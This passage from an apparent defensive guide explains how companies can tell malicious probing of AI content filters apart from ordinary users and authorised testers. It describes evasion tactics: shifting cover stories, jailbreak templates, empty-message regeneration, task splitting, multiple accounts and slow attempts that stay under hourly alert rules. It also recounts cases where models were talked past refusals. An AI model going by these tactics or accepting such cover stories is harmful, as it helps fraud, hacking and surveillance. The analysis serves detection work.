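A passed prompt is also much weaker evidence of innocence than a successful connection. A scanner succeeds when it happens to find a working service, but a skilful prober can word a harmful request so that the filter misses it, and the test would then count that request as evidence of innocence. Jung and colleagues warn that a scanner could hide by mixing in connections to servers known to exist. A prober can hide more easily, by mixing in ordinary requests. With the invented numbers, seven requests for recipes would cancel out one block.

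Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, deal with a related weakness. The original test stops watching a computer once it seems harmless, which is no use if a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, infects it the next day. Their version never lets Λ fall below 1:

new Λ = the larger of 1 and (old Λ × the factor for the latest attempt)

Past good behaviour therefore doesn't offset later blocks, though ordinary requests can still offset an earlier one. For prompts, this would help detect an intruder who takes over an employee's account after months of ordinary use. But testing also continues indefinitely, so a harmless user has more chances to trigger a false alert.

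A failed connection is also a simpler fact than a block. It means that nothing answered at that address, whereas a block depends on a classifier's judgement, which may change after an update. Networks also change as machines and services come and go, which is why Alsaleh and van Oorschot re-examined the test in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*.

Finally, the test can't determine purpose. Of the 33 harmless computers it wrongly flagged at the laboratory, 29 were web crawlers, which visit pages for search engines, or proxies, which pass on traffic for many users. The crawlers really were scanning, and Jung and colleagues consider it a policy decision whether a site should welcome them. A company faces much the same difficulties with the authorised tester and the shared service identity.

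### Estimating the missing numbers

A company that wants to apply Bayes' rule needs an estimate of the base rate. Herley and Schechter propose a way to estimate the equivalent figure for password guessing. They first show why it is needed. Suppose that 95% of an attacker's guesses are failures with one of the 100 most common passwords, compared with only 0.5% of legitimate attempts. The likelihood ratio is 190. Even with that ratio fixed, the odds that a given login is malicious could differ by a factor of about 100, because malicious traffic might make up 50% of the total at one time and 1% at another.

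Their method relies on ordinary people mistyping or forgetting their passwords at a fairly steady rate. If 7% of legitimate attempts fail, there are 70 failures for every 930 successes. A group of accounts with 930 successes and 170 failures therefore has about 100 more failures than expected, which probably come from attackers. To find the normal rate, the researchers divide the traffic into large groups and use the one with the lowest ratio of failures to successes, since attacks can raise this ratio but not lower it.

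Herley and Schechter assume that legitimate users fail at the same rate in every group. This is plausible for typing errors but not for content filters, so their method would give wrong results if applied to blocks. Suppose the personnel department has 20 blocks for every 10,000 passed requests and the fraud department has 300. The method would treat the personnel department's rate as normal and attribute 280 of every 300 blocks in the fraud department to malicious users.

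They suggest handling known differences separately, such as the difference between phones and ordinary keyboards. A company could likewise compare fraud analysts only with other fraud analysts. But the full method works best with millions of users, and a company's group of fraud analysts would be much smaller. The method also assumes that attackers rarely succeed. A password guesser succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts at best, whereas Bedrock's guardrail missed almost half of the harmful finance requests in the *Poly-Guard* test.

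Herley and Schechter need an indirect method because nobody can tell from a single login whether it was malicious. Prompts are easier to judge, since a reviewer can often learn a great deal from reading a conversation. A company that can read its prompts can therefore estimate precision directly by investigating a random sample of alerts. If 5 of 80 alerts lead to accounts that were probing, precision is about 6%, although with such a small sample the true figure could easily be 3% or 13%.

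## What the sequence of requests reveals

A reviewer who reads an account's prompts in order can see what the person changed after each block, which a count of blocked requests doesn't show. Some changes are good evidence of probing, but others are what almost anyone does when a program misunderstands them.

### Two accounts with six blocks each

Suppose two accounts each have six misconduct blocks with HIGH confidence, at the same times as in the example log. A woman uses account A to ask about a letter her aunt has received. Her chat program shows only that something went wrong, so she presses "try again" whenever she gets back to her desk. Account B is used by a man who is trying to get his own aunt's savings.

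| Time | Account A | Account B: what he asks for | Account B: the purpose he gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02 | Is this letter a scam? | How to get a forgetful aunt to sign over her savings | None |
| 14:09 | The same message | The same | A scene in a novel |
| 14:17 | The same message | The same | Training for bank staff |
| 14:26 | The same message | What the aunt should say if the bank asks questions | A university essay |
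| 14:41 | The same message | The same | He is her carer and she has agreed |
| 14:55 | The same message | The same, for a bank that he names | A scene in a novel |

If each block has a single label, Elastic's rule counts a total of six for each account and raises the same alert. But account A's blocks all come from one request, which nobody changed after it was blocked, so there is no sign that anyone was searching for wording that would pass.

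In account B, the man keeps changing his explanation while pursuing the same aim. He is unlikely to be a novelist, a trainer, a student and a carer with the same problem in the same hour. The last request is also odd for a novelist, who could invent a bank.

The sequence of requests can greatly change the probability of probing, as some invented figures illustrate. In the earlier worked example, an alert raised that probability from 0.1% to about 6%. Suppose that, among accounts with an alert, 10% of the probing ones and 40% of the others contain only copies of one message, as Account A does. The probability that Account A is probing then falls to about 1.5%. Suppose also that 30% of the probing accounts and 0.5% of the others give several incompatible purposes for one aim, as Account B does. The probability that Account B is probing then rises to about 78%.

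Account B's requests still don't prove a harmful purpose, because an authorised tester might try the same excuses to see which one gets past the filter.

### Measuring rewording

A program can find exact copies by comparing the text. Finding reformulations is harder, because the program has to compare meanings. It usually does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists are is their cosine similarity:

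similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

To calculate a · b, we multiply each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then add up the results. |a| is the length of list a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a similarity near 0 means the texts have little in common.

For example, suppose that a blocked request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), a reworded version has (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a question about soup has (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three lists have a length of 1, so only the top of the fraction matters:

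- blocked request and reworded version: 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96
- blocked request and soup question: 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36

Real embeddings are much longer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used lists of 1,024 numbers to find near-identical prompts in public chat logs. The study treats opening messages as near-duplicates from a similarity of 0.95 and as near-verbatim copies from 0.99. Some of the published pairs show what the scores mean in practice:

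| One message | Another message | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A request for a violent speech by a gangster | The same text | 1.00 |
| Instructions for a role play | A variant of the same template | 0.94 |
| Something bad to say when cursing at neighbours | Something harmful to say when destroying someone's house | 0.90 |
| A program to "destroy world" | An exam question about a facial nerve | 0.28 |

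The messages about the neighbours and the house describe different acts but score 0.90, probably because they follow the same template. A monitoring tool with a threshold of 0.85 would classify the second as a reformulation of the first.

The opposite mistake is likely with account B. Each new excuse adds words about novels, banks or universities, which would probably lower the similarity even though the man still wants the same thing. It therefore helps to separate the request in each message from the stated purpose, then compare the requests with each other and the purposes with each other. With only six prompts, a reviewer can do this by reading.

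The scores are more useful if the program compares only the text that the user has just added, leaving out any resent conversation. It should also compare each request with all the earlier blocked ones, because people return to old ideas. The man in account B, for example, goes back to his novel after trying three other explanations.

Repetition matters more when the model itself refuses, because its answers vary. Some users take advantage of this by sending an empty message, which makes the model answer again. In one group of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Kireyev found that 41% of the messages users sent after a refusal were empty, compared with 1.3% of those sent after the model had answered the request, so accidents can't explain many of the empty messages. In a spot check, the new answer often contained what the model had just refused to provide. Similarity scores can't identify these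 repeated attempts because an empty message has no text to compare.

### What ordinary users do after a refusal

Rewording is strong evidence of probing only if harmless users rarely do it. The best available indication of how common rewording is comes from Kireyev's data, which are drawn from two public collections of conversations. WildChat's come from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M's come from a research site where visitors could try models from several developers.

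The main analysis includes about 22,200 conversations in which the model refused the opening message. OpenAI's moderation system gave each of these opening messages at least a slight risk score. The user sent another message in 3,046 of the conversations (14%), and a language model sorted these follow-ups into categories. For comparison, it also sorted 2,000 follow-ups to requests that the original model had answered.

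| What the user did next | Per 1,000 refused conversations | Share of non-empty follow-ups to a refusal | Share of non-empty follow-ups to an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent nothing more | 863 | | |
| Repeated, reworded or refined the request | 69 | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tried a jailbreak tactic, such as a persona, manipulation or threats | 23 | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Sent an empty message | 18 | | |
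| Changed the subject | 12 | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained without asking again | 10 | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Other, including thanks and small talk | 5 | 4.3% | 1.9% |

The figures per 1,000 are calculated from the counts in the paper. Most users sent nothing more in the conversation, but the refusal may not be why they stopped, since many chats end after one answer anyway. To isolate the effect of refusal, Kireyev compared near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of 13 groups of conversations and had no clear effect in the other six.

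Some people who left a conversation tried again in a new one. One user sent the same long question twice in a month, abandoned the conversation where the model refused, and continued the one where it answered. An account's full log would include both attempts.

Among users who wrote something after a refusal, the most common reaction was to ask again. Asking again is normal in any chat. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which also draws on WildChat, found that about 43% of users' messages after the first were new attempts at an earlier request. Few of these can be reactions to refusals, since *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in fewer than 1% of sampled WildChat responses and about 2.5% of those from LMSYS.

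People often reword a request because the first result was nearly right. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that 44.4% of chat users of a creative assistant reformulated their requests, mostly to adjust what it had produced ("make it bluer"). The paper therefore counts these corrections separately from failed searches. A company looking for probing should likewise count rewording only when it follows a block or a refusal.

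A single reworded request is weak evidence of probing. Suppose every prober rewords a refused request, and 58% of the harmless users who write again do the same. A rewording then multiplies the odds that the user is probing by at most 1 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.7.

An account with six blocks has already kept asking after a refusal, so the fair comparison is with other people who kept asking. Comparing the prober with everybody who received a refusal would make the result look much stronger. Only about 7% of them asked again, which would give a factor of about 14.

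Five rewordings in a row should be stronger evidence of probing than one, but it's hard to say by how much. If 58.3% of harmless users reworded at every step, regardless of what they had done before, only 6.7% would do it five times, and five rewordings could be up to 15 times as likely from someone probing as from a harmless user. The true ratio is probably lower, because someone who has already reworded a request twice is presumably more likely than average to do it again. Kireyev's categories cover only the first message after the first refusal, and no figures for longer sequences have turned up.

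There are other reasons to be cautious about these rates. The category for asking again includes exact copies of the request. Both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers, so some of the people who reworded requests were probing. The data also concern refusals by models, and users may react differently when a filter blocks them, especially if the message doesn't explain what went wrong.

The categories don't show how many people explained themselves either. A user who adds "I'm a nurse" when asking again would probably count as having reworded the request. This omission matters because an explanation given after a block is one of the hardest signals to interpret.

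### Changes in the stated purpose

An honest person whose request is refused has a good reason to explain the request. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) about mental health conversations, users described feeling misjudged when a model treated harmless messages as risky. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age. Another wanted the model to ask what somebody means before it refuses.

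Explaining the purpose of a refused request also works. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) took 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, and had a language model write the user's later messages in 5,970 conversations. One simulated user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that this is for a marketing course. Others repeat the request with its purpose included, approach the subject from a different angle, object to the refusal or simply rephrase.

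The researchers tested 14 models and measured how much of the harmless information that the user needed each one provided:

| Part of the conversation | Information provided, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- |
| First answer only | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| Whole conversation, no explanation of purpose | 15.3% to 49.6% |
| Whole conversation, with an explanation | 37.0% to 75.2% |

These users are simulated, so the study can show why real people might explain themselves, but not how often they do. People who lie can use the same tactic.

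*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, describes a hacker whom Google links to China. The hacker asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking, and Gemini gave useful help.

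The hacker seems to have learned from this. According to Google, the hacker used the same excuse for several weeks in many later prompts about phishing, breaking into systems and building web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a web server.

The hacker's excuse is suspicious both because it appeared only after a refusal and because it then accompanied requests about specific software and email services for weeks. Google notes that the same prompts would be harmless from a real competitor, and the students in Campbell and colleagues' study of a cyber defence competition made very similar claims truthfully.

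The case might also be hard to detect by counting blocks. In the exchange that Google recounts, the hacker changed his story after one refusal, and the new story worked. A rule triggered by six blocks in an hour would have missed that exchange, even if refusals counted as blocks. Google says that Gemini gave safety responses during the hacker's wider activity, but doesn't say how many or how close together they were, so we can't tell whether a count would have caught him at another point.

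In the same report, Google describes TEMP.Zagros, a hacking group backed by the Iranian state. Its members received safety responses while researching custom malware, and to get round them they claimed to be working on a final university project, writing a paper or preparing an international article on cybersecurity. These excuses are compatible with each other, since a student may write papers, so they would be weaker evidence than the four stories in account B.

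The group also made the mistake of asking for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its operations. A reviewer should therefore read the material people paste in as well as the reasons they give.

In a more recent case, a user persisted after a refusal, though perhaps without changing their story. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts linked to Chinese public and state security bodies. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing dissent. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Anthropic doesn't say what the later prompts were.

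We can't learn from these cases how often a changed story leads to a correct or mistaken accusation. The companies published them because they had caught the people involved, and Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse". The reports omit hackers who escaped notice and honest students who gave the same explanation after a refusal. A company would need data on both groups to work out an error rate.

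Other attackers have their story ready from the start. According to Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign, quoted in Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, the hackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was doing defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small tasks that seemed innocent. Because they began with a cover story, they may have had little reason to change it. A stated purpose that stays the same is therefore weak evidence of innocence.

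When a person's stated purpose changes, a reviewer can ask whether the new explanation adds to the old one or replaces it. If someone asks how cheque fraud works and later mentions a job at a bank, the job fits the original question. If the same person then claims to be a novelist, one of the two explanations is probably false. But people sometimes do have two purposes, and several people may share an account, so the reviewer should check both possibilities.

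### Persistence on one aim

The fraud analyst and the man in account B both keep asking about fraud. The analyst has six scams to examine, so she would still have five questions left if the filter allowed the first. The man would have little reason to continue if he got a full answer to his first question. This suggests checking whether an answer to the first blocked request would have made the later ones unnecessary.

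The test can distinguish a specific aim from a general interest in a subject, but it can't distinguish probing from ordinary stubbornness. The woman in account A also needs only one answer. Someone with an urgent, harmless question may reword it several times because only the answer will solve their problem.

It also fails when a person splits an aim into parts, because the person then needs every answer. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking operator who wanted help stealing passwords and keeping control of computers after a break-in. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, so the operator mostly asked for pieces of code that could serve as building blocks. The operator also used several accounts, which would split any count of refusals among them.

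Each request in a sequence may look ordinary on its own. In a case involving a Korean-language group, OpenAI found requests about browser extensions and cryptocurrency transactions, and said many of them could have legitimate uses. Anthropic had a similar problem with two units linked to Iranian security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to build surveillance software.

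In these cases, the refusals show only where someone stated their aim openly. The requests before and after them may reveal more. OpenAI (2025) says it looks at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions" for its threat reports.

A user can also pursue an aim through editing requests after a model has refused to help with it directly. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same person asked it to edit status reports about other covert operations. A request to improve a report's wording can look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the report.

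A reviewer who already suspects an account may be able to read a hidden aim into almost any set of technical questions. One safeguard is to write down the supposed aim and then check how many of the account's other requests have nothing to do with it. If a programmer asks about passwords twice and about invoices 80 times, password theft poorly describes the requests as a whole.

### Towards or away from harmful detail

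People often describe a suspicious sequence as "escalating", but the word can refer to tone, tactics or content. Kireyev measured escalation in tactics, such as adding a jailbreak. A user can escalate in tactics, or in tone by starting to swear, without asking for anything more dangerous.

Refusals can cause some of this escalation. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes refusals repeated word for word as a dead end, where the user either escalates or stops. An angry fifth message may therefore be more a reaction to the first four answers than evidence of what the user plans to do.

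To judge the content, a reviewer can rate each request by how much usable harmful detail it seeks. Suppose that 1 stands for general background and 5 for complete instructions, and that two people produce these invented sequences:

| Request | Person looking for the limit | Novelist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Level 5, blocked | Level 1, passed |
| 2 | Level 2, passed | Level 2, passed |
| 3 | Level 4, blocked | Level 3, passed |
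| 4 | Level 3, passed | Level 4, blocked |
| 5 | Level 4 in new words, blocked | Level 3, passed |

The novelist's requests rise steadily from level 1 to level 4. Most people learn about a subject in this order, starting with the basics and then asking for detail, even though it looks more like escalation. When the filter blocks the fourth request, the novelist accepts a less detailed answer and stops.

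The other person starts at the top, drops to level 2, and asks for more again as soon as a request is answered. The requests close in on the line between levels 3 and 4, as they would if the person were trying to find the limit. Moving away from harmful detail can therefore be part of probing if the person goes back up after a request has passed.

You can't see this pattern in a list of blocked requests. The list would include three of the first person's requests and one of the novelist's, but it would leave out the requests that passed, which show how each person reacted to an answer.

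Reviewers should also avoid judging a conversation's direction from the model's answers alone. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, a language model scored every answer for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. In conversations where the simulated user explained a harmless purpose, the score rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points after the first answer, depending on which model was answering. Part of this rise occurs because each conversation receives the score of its most harmful answer, so extra answers can raise the score but never lower it.

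### Attempts to disguise a request

Some people try to disguise a request by wrapping it in a role play, putting it in another language, or writing it in a form that people can decode but a filter may not recognise. Doing this right after the plain version is blocked is strong evidence of a deliberate attempt to get past the filter, because the person has already shown that they can ask plainly.

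A disguise present from the first request is harder to judge because it may have an innocent explanation. Programmers often paste encoded data into chats, and bilingual people switch languages without thinking about it. Many people also use euphemisms for illness, sex or debt because they are embarrassed.

Role play is particularly ambiguous because fans share long sets of instructions for it. Two of the messages Kireyev matched were versions of the same template, which tells the model to stay in character at all times. Kireyev regards this family of templates as a jailbreak. A person who copied one from a forum to write a romance may not know which of its sentences are meant to weaken the model's safeguards.

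Copied jailbreaks also reveal little about a person's skill, because professionals use them too. In one message in the data, the user suggests that a text from GitHub, a code-sharing site, might help, and then pastes in a well-known jailbreak. Computer Weekly reports that a government-backed hacking group similarly copied publicly available prompts into Gemini and added basic instructions for a piece of code.

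In Kireyev's comparison, jailbreak tactics made up 19.5% of non-empty follow-ups to a refusal and 6.5% of those to an answer. Some of this difference may be because models are more likely to refuse people who were already planning to use such tactics. The difference is still consistent with some people turning to a jailbreak only when a direct request fails. A jailbreak after a refusal is among the clearest available signs of deliberate probing, but it is much weaker evidence of why the person wants the answer.

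### Timing

Gaps of a few seconds between requests usually point to software, such as automatic retries. A person who writes their own new explanation after a block needs longer.

The blocks in accounts A and B are between 7 and 15 minutes apart. In that time, a user could either think of a new excuse or take a break, so the timing doesn't distinguish the two accounts.

Twenty different versions of one request in a minute almost certainly come from a program, which could be an attacker's tool, an employer's test or an agent that rephrases failed steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work without human help. The speed of requests in such a campaign would mainly reflect the software, so dismissing rapid blocks as a technical fault without reading them would be a mistake.

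The time of day is weaker evidence. The security company Anvilogic, summarising OpenAI's findings, reports that the Korean-language group used ChatGPT during narrow work windows. Regular hours suggest that the requests are part of someone's job, but that job could be a legitimate one, such as fraud analysis. Timing could be more useful for linking several accounts, if they always start and stop being active together.

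Longer periods also matter. The hacker Google described used the capture-the-flag excuse for weeks, but Elastic's rule covers only the previous 60 minutes. Someone who tries one new wording every morning would never reach six blocks in an hour, yet the sequence could be just as deliberate as account B's.

There is little research on the time between messages. The LMSYS collection has no timestamps. WildChat does, but Kireyev used them to check whether refusal rates changed over the months, so the study doesn't show how quickly people tried again. A company could measure this in its own logs, ideally for harmless accounts as well as those it has caught.

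### After the last block

Serious attackers sometimes stop after being blocked, so stopping doesn't show that a request wasn't serious. Computer Weekly reports that the group with the copied prompts asked Gemini for a tool to overload websites with traffic. Gemini declined, and the group abandoned the session.

The person may also have switched to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A company that sees only its own logs can't tell a user who gave up from one who switched to a competitor.

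Ordinary analysis of user behaviour has the same problem on a smaller scale. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* describes a creative assistant whose users sometimes exported their work after leaving the chat. The system recorded the export under a new session, so the chat looked abandoned. A reviewer should similarly look for new conversations on the same account before deciding that someone gave up.

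A complaint is slightly more reassuring than silence, because it suggests that the person expected the system to accept the request. In Kireyev's data, complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer. But a dishonest user can also easily complain that the model is being unfair.

A return to ordinary work reveals more about a person's purpose if it is related to the blocked requests. After finishing with the scam messages, the fraud analyst might ask for help with a letter warning customers about them, which would make her purpose much clearer. A request for a soup recipe would reveal very little, because someone committing fraud might ask for one too.

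The blocks may also have stopped because the last attempt succeeded, so the most important things to read are the first related request that passed and the model's answer to it. If the man in account B sends a seventh version at 15:10 and receives usable advice, the log of blocks still ends at 14:55.

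## Who is probing, and with what permission

The man in account B was almost certainly looking for wording that would pass, but an authorised tester could have sent the same six prompts. The reviewer can tell the two apart only by finding out who sent the prompts and whether anyone gave that person permission.

### Why people test a model's limits

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who deliberately tried to make language models misbehave. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They also asked interviewees to demonstrate an attack, and sorted what they said into themes.

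The participants included staff at Microsoft and Google, academics, an artist and somebody who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They described several motives:

| Motive | Example from the interviews |
| --- | --- |
| Curiosity | One participant would wonder whether a model would do something, then lose an hour or two trying to make it happen |
| Fun | Another asked whether the activity needed a purpose at all |
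| Concern about harm | A third wanted people to see that safeguards fail against a clever opponent |
| Work | One hoped that somebody would hire him to do it |
| Recognition | One had posted a ChatGPT rewrite of a pop song in the style of Chaucer, and about 100,000 people saw it |

Most participants were mainly interested in the activity for its own sake and did it in their own time.

Some participants treated attacking the model as a game, trying to get it to suggest crimes or describe ways to evade tax. Those requests arguably fit Bedrock's definition of misconduct. One participant challenged friends and family to play. Most participants who weren't professionals said a single attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, so an evening of play could easily produce six blocks in an hour.

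A reviewer couldn't have told the participants from criminals by their methods. They invented characters for the model to play, claimed authority, regenerated answers and started new conversations when an old one stopped being useful. Most kept no organised record of what they had tried, so an honest hobbyist might have no notes to show.

These interviews don't measure how common malicious probing is. The researchers studied people who openly shared their attacks, and acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also made harmless intent part of their definition of the activity, which excludes fraudsters. ChatGPT was new at the time and may have attracted more curious people than a bank's assistant would today.

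The study shows that people have ordinary, harmless reasons for deliberate probing. Suppose that 5 in 100 deliberate probers want help with something harmful. Then, even if a reviewer is certain that an account is probing, the probability that it is malicious is only 5% without other evidence.

### Signals from outside the prompts

Some of that evidence comes from account records and from people who know the user. The company that provides the model, the company that runs the application and the user's employer can each see different parts of it:

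| Signal | Model provider | Company running the application | Employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's role | Usually only after a verification process | Perhaps, from sign-up details | Yes |
| A registered test | Only if somebody reports it | Yes, for tests of its own application | Yes, for tests it ordered |
| Person or program | Partly, from the credentials and timing | Yes, for its own software | Yes, for its own accounts |
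| Signs of a stolen account | New addresses and devices | Unusual sign-ins | Travel, lost laptops and other sign-ins |
| Linked accounts | Across its customers | Within the application | Within the company |
| Earlier violations | On its own service | In its own application | In security and staff records |

One company may fill more than one of these positions. When separate companies fill them, a provider may know that an account is new but not that its owner works in a fraud department.

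A person's job can explain why they ask about a subject. The fraud analyst's employer would expect her to ask about scams, but the same job would give a dishonest analyst a plausible excuse. The lack of a relevant job is weak evidence of malice, since the person at the cannabis farm had no professional reason to attack a language model. People also change roles, and a staff directory may still list someone under their old department.

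A record of a registered test is useful only if its account, dates and target match those of the blocked requests. Suppose a bank registers a test of its own chatbot from Monday to Friday. On Saturday, someone using the tester's account asks how to get past another bank's checks. The test may have run late, but that wouldn't explain why the request was about another bank.

The organisation that gave permission also matters. HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, offers a template policy for AI testing. It covers research on the adopting company's own systems and states that the company can't authorise research on anyone else's. So if a bank lets a tester attack its chatbot, the provider of the underlying model may still not allow it.

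An automated attack may be an authorised test. Inie and colleagues mention garak, a tool that sends attacks to a model so that its owner can assess its security, but a criminal could write a similar tool. Knowing that a program sent the requests mostly helps the reviewer find the right person to ask whether they were authorised.

Elastic's instructions for reviewers include checks for a stolen account. A sign-in from a new country is suspicious, but the employee may be on holiday or using a service that hides her location. An intruder who controls the employee's laptop may leave no unusual address. It makes sense to check for theft before relying on the user's role or permissions, because a thief gains both with the account. If the account was stolen, the requests may well be malicious even though its owner has done nothing wrong.

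A shared payment card, device or internet address can reveal that someone is splitting their work across accounts, like the Russian-speaking operator whom OpenAI found using several. But everyone in a university building may share an address, and strangers often paste in the same jailbreak, so neither match is enough to show that two accounts belong to the same person.

A researcher may also have several accounts because a company closed the first. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes an artist whose investigation of the image generator Midjourney led to repeated suspensions without warning or justification. Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open a new account. Those details could also make a returning researcher look like a criminal evading a ban.

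The artist's history would contain several suspensions, so a reviewer needs to know what each one was for. A violation that somebody investigated and confirmed is much better evidence than an automatic penalty, but its subject still matters. Having once asked for insulting jokes doesn't make somebody more likely to be planning a fraud.

### How OpenAI records permission

Companies can also vet users in advance and record the result on their accounts. OpenAI does this for security work through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now also calls Daybreak Access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

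OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began as a pilot in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), trusted users still couldn't create malware, steal data or test systems without authorisation.

In August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI describes the arrangement in late 2026 as follows:

| Access | Who can get it | Intended work | What changes |
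| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Ordinary users | Code review, patching and general defence | Nothing |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking patches | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after a separate review | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on more of the general ones |

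Individuals can't apply for Red access, though a few have it as an exception. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a weakness in software.

Individuals who want Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is signing in. The key makes it harder for a thief to use an approved account, but the owner could still misuse it.

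OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a longer process for organisations. The organisation submits a form and completes a business check, and OpenAI then decides whether it is eligible and for which tier. The confirmation identifies the approved users, models and projects. The organisation's administrators then switch on access for particular people or a particular project. Red also requires staff to sign in through their employer's system (single sign-on). By default, requests through the programming interface to GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted of the specialised models, must come from approved internet addresses.

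According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Blue approval applies only to the authorised person or service, and only for a given project, model and product. An employee who switches from an approved project to her personal account is no longer covered.

OpenAI's approval to use the model doesn't include permission to test any particular target. Suppose a security firm has Red access and a hospital hires it to test the booking system. Only the hospital can authorise that test. If the firm also looks for weaknesses in the payroll system, which the hospital excluded, it breaks both its agreement with the hospital and OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse, which covers work that exceeds the authorisation somebody was given. OpenAI advises developers to enforce such limits on agents by checking each sensitive action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out.

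Approval also does not allow a firm to pass its access on to customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes approved partners that test other companies' systems while keeping control of the model themselves. In the hospital example, OpenAI's records would therefore identify the security firm, while the hospital would hold the agreement that sets the limits of the test.

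Daybreak lets people use a model to test software and networks, but its intended uses don't include trying to defeat the model's own safeguards. A person with Blue access who gives six false reasons for one refused request may therefore be probing the model without permission, even if she is allowed to test the system the request concerns.

### Why approved users still meet refusals

An approved user can also collect a lot of refusals by accident. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often its models completed requests about advanced attacks, such as getting round a login check:

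| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI took these measurements itself, using requests that go beyond the work Blue is meant for. Blue approval made almost no difference to these requests. OpenAI explains that Blue removed the separate safeguards that screen requests, but the model itself still refused. For such requests, approval could reduce the number of blocks in a log without giving the user more help. OpenAI has since warned that approved users may encounter both blocks and refusals, including when a request is too ambiguous.

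Settings also cause refusals. Daybreak is off by default, and in some products the user must switch it on before making a request. OpenAI's guide for organisations includes a test prompt that asks for a working exploit for a known vulnerability. If the model refuses, OpenAI instructs the administrator to check the settings, correct any mistake and run the test again. Someone with a misconfigured project could therefore ask for the same exploit several times in an hour while following OpenAI's instructions.

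A reviewer of Bedrock logs may be able to see which type of access a request used, because OpenAI gives Daybreak Blue its own model name on Bedrock and Red uses a specialised model. But the customer's own guardrail is a separate system, so it could presumably still block a request despite OpenAI's approval.

A lost approval, like an old suspension, can be mistaken for evidence of misuse. OpenAI removed some people's Blue access because of a technical error in its verification process, and apologised. People can also lose access when their plan lapses or they no longer have a suitable security key.

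### A typed claim and a checked record

A typed claim of permission is easy to fake, as the hacker in Google's report showed. A record that somebody else has checked is stronger evidence because a malicious person can't easily produce one. Suppose that a reviewer thinks an account is equally likely to belong to an honest tester or a malicious prober. With these invented rates, Bayes' rule gives:

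| Evidence | Share of honest testers | Share of malicious probers | Probability that the tester is honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A typed claim of permission | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| A record that matches the account, dates and target | 90% | 1% | 99% |
| No such record, where 90% of honest testers have one | 10% | 99% | 9% |
| No such record, where 10% of honest testers have one | 90% | 99% | 48% |

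The 1% in the second row allows for stolen accounts and dishonest employees. The last two rows differ only in how easily an honest person can get permission. A missing record is a serious warning at a company that registers its tests, but it's almost no evidence against an independent researcher whom no company has offered a way to register.

### Researchers without permission

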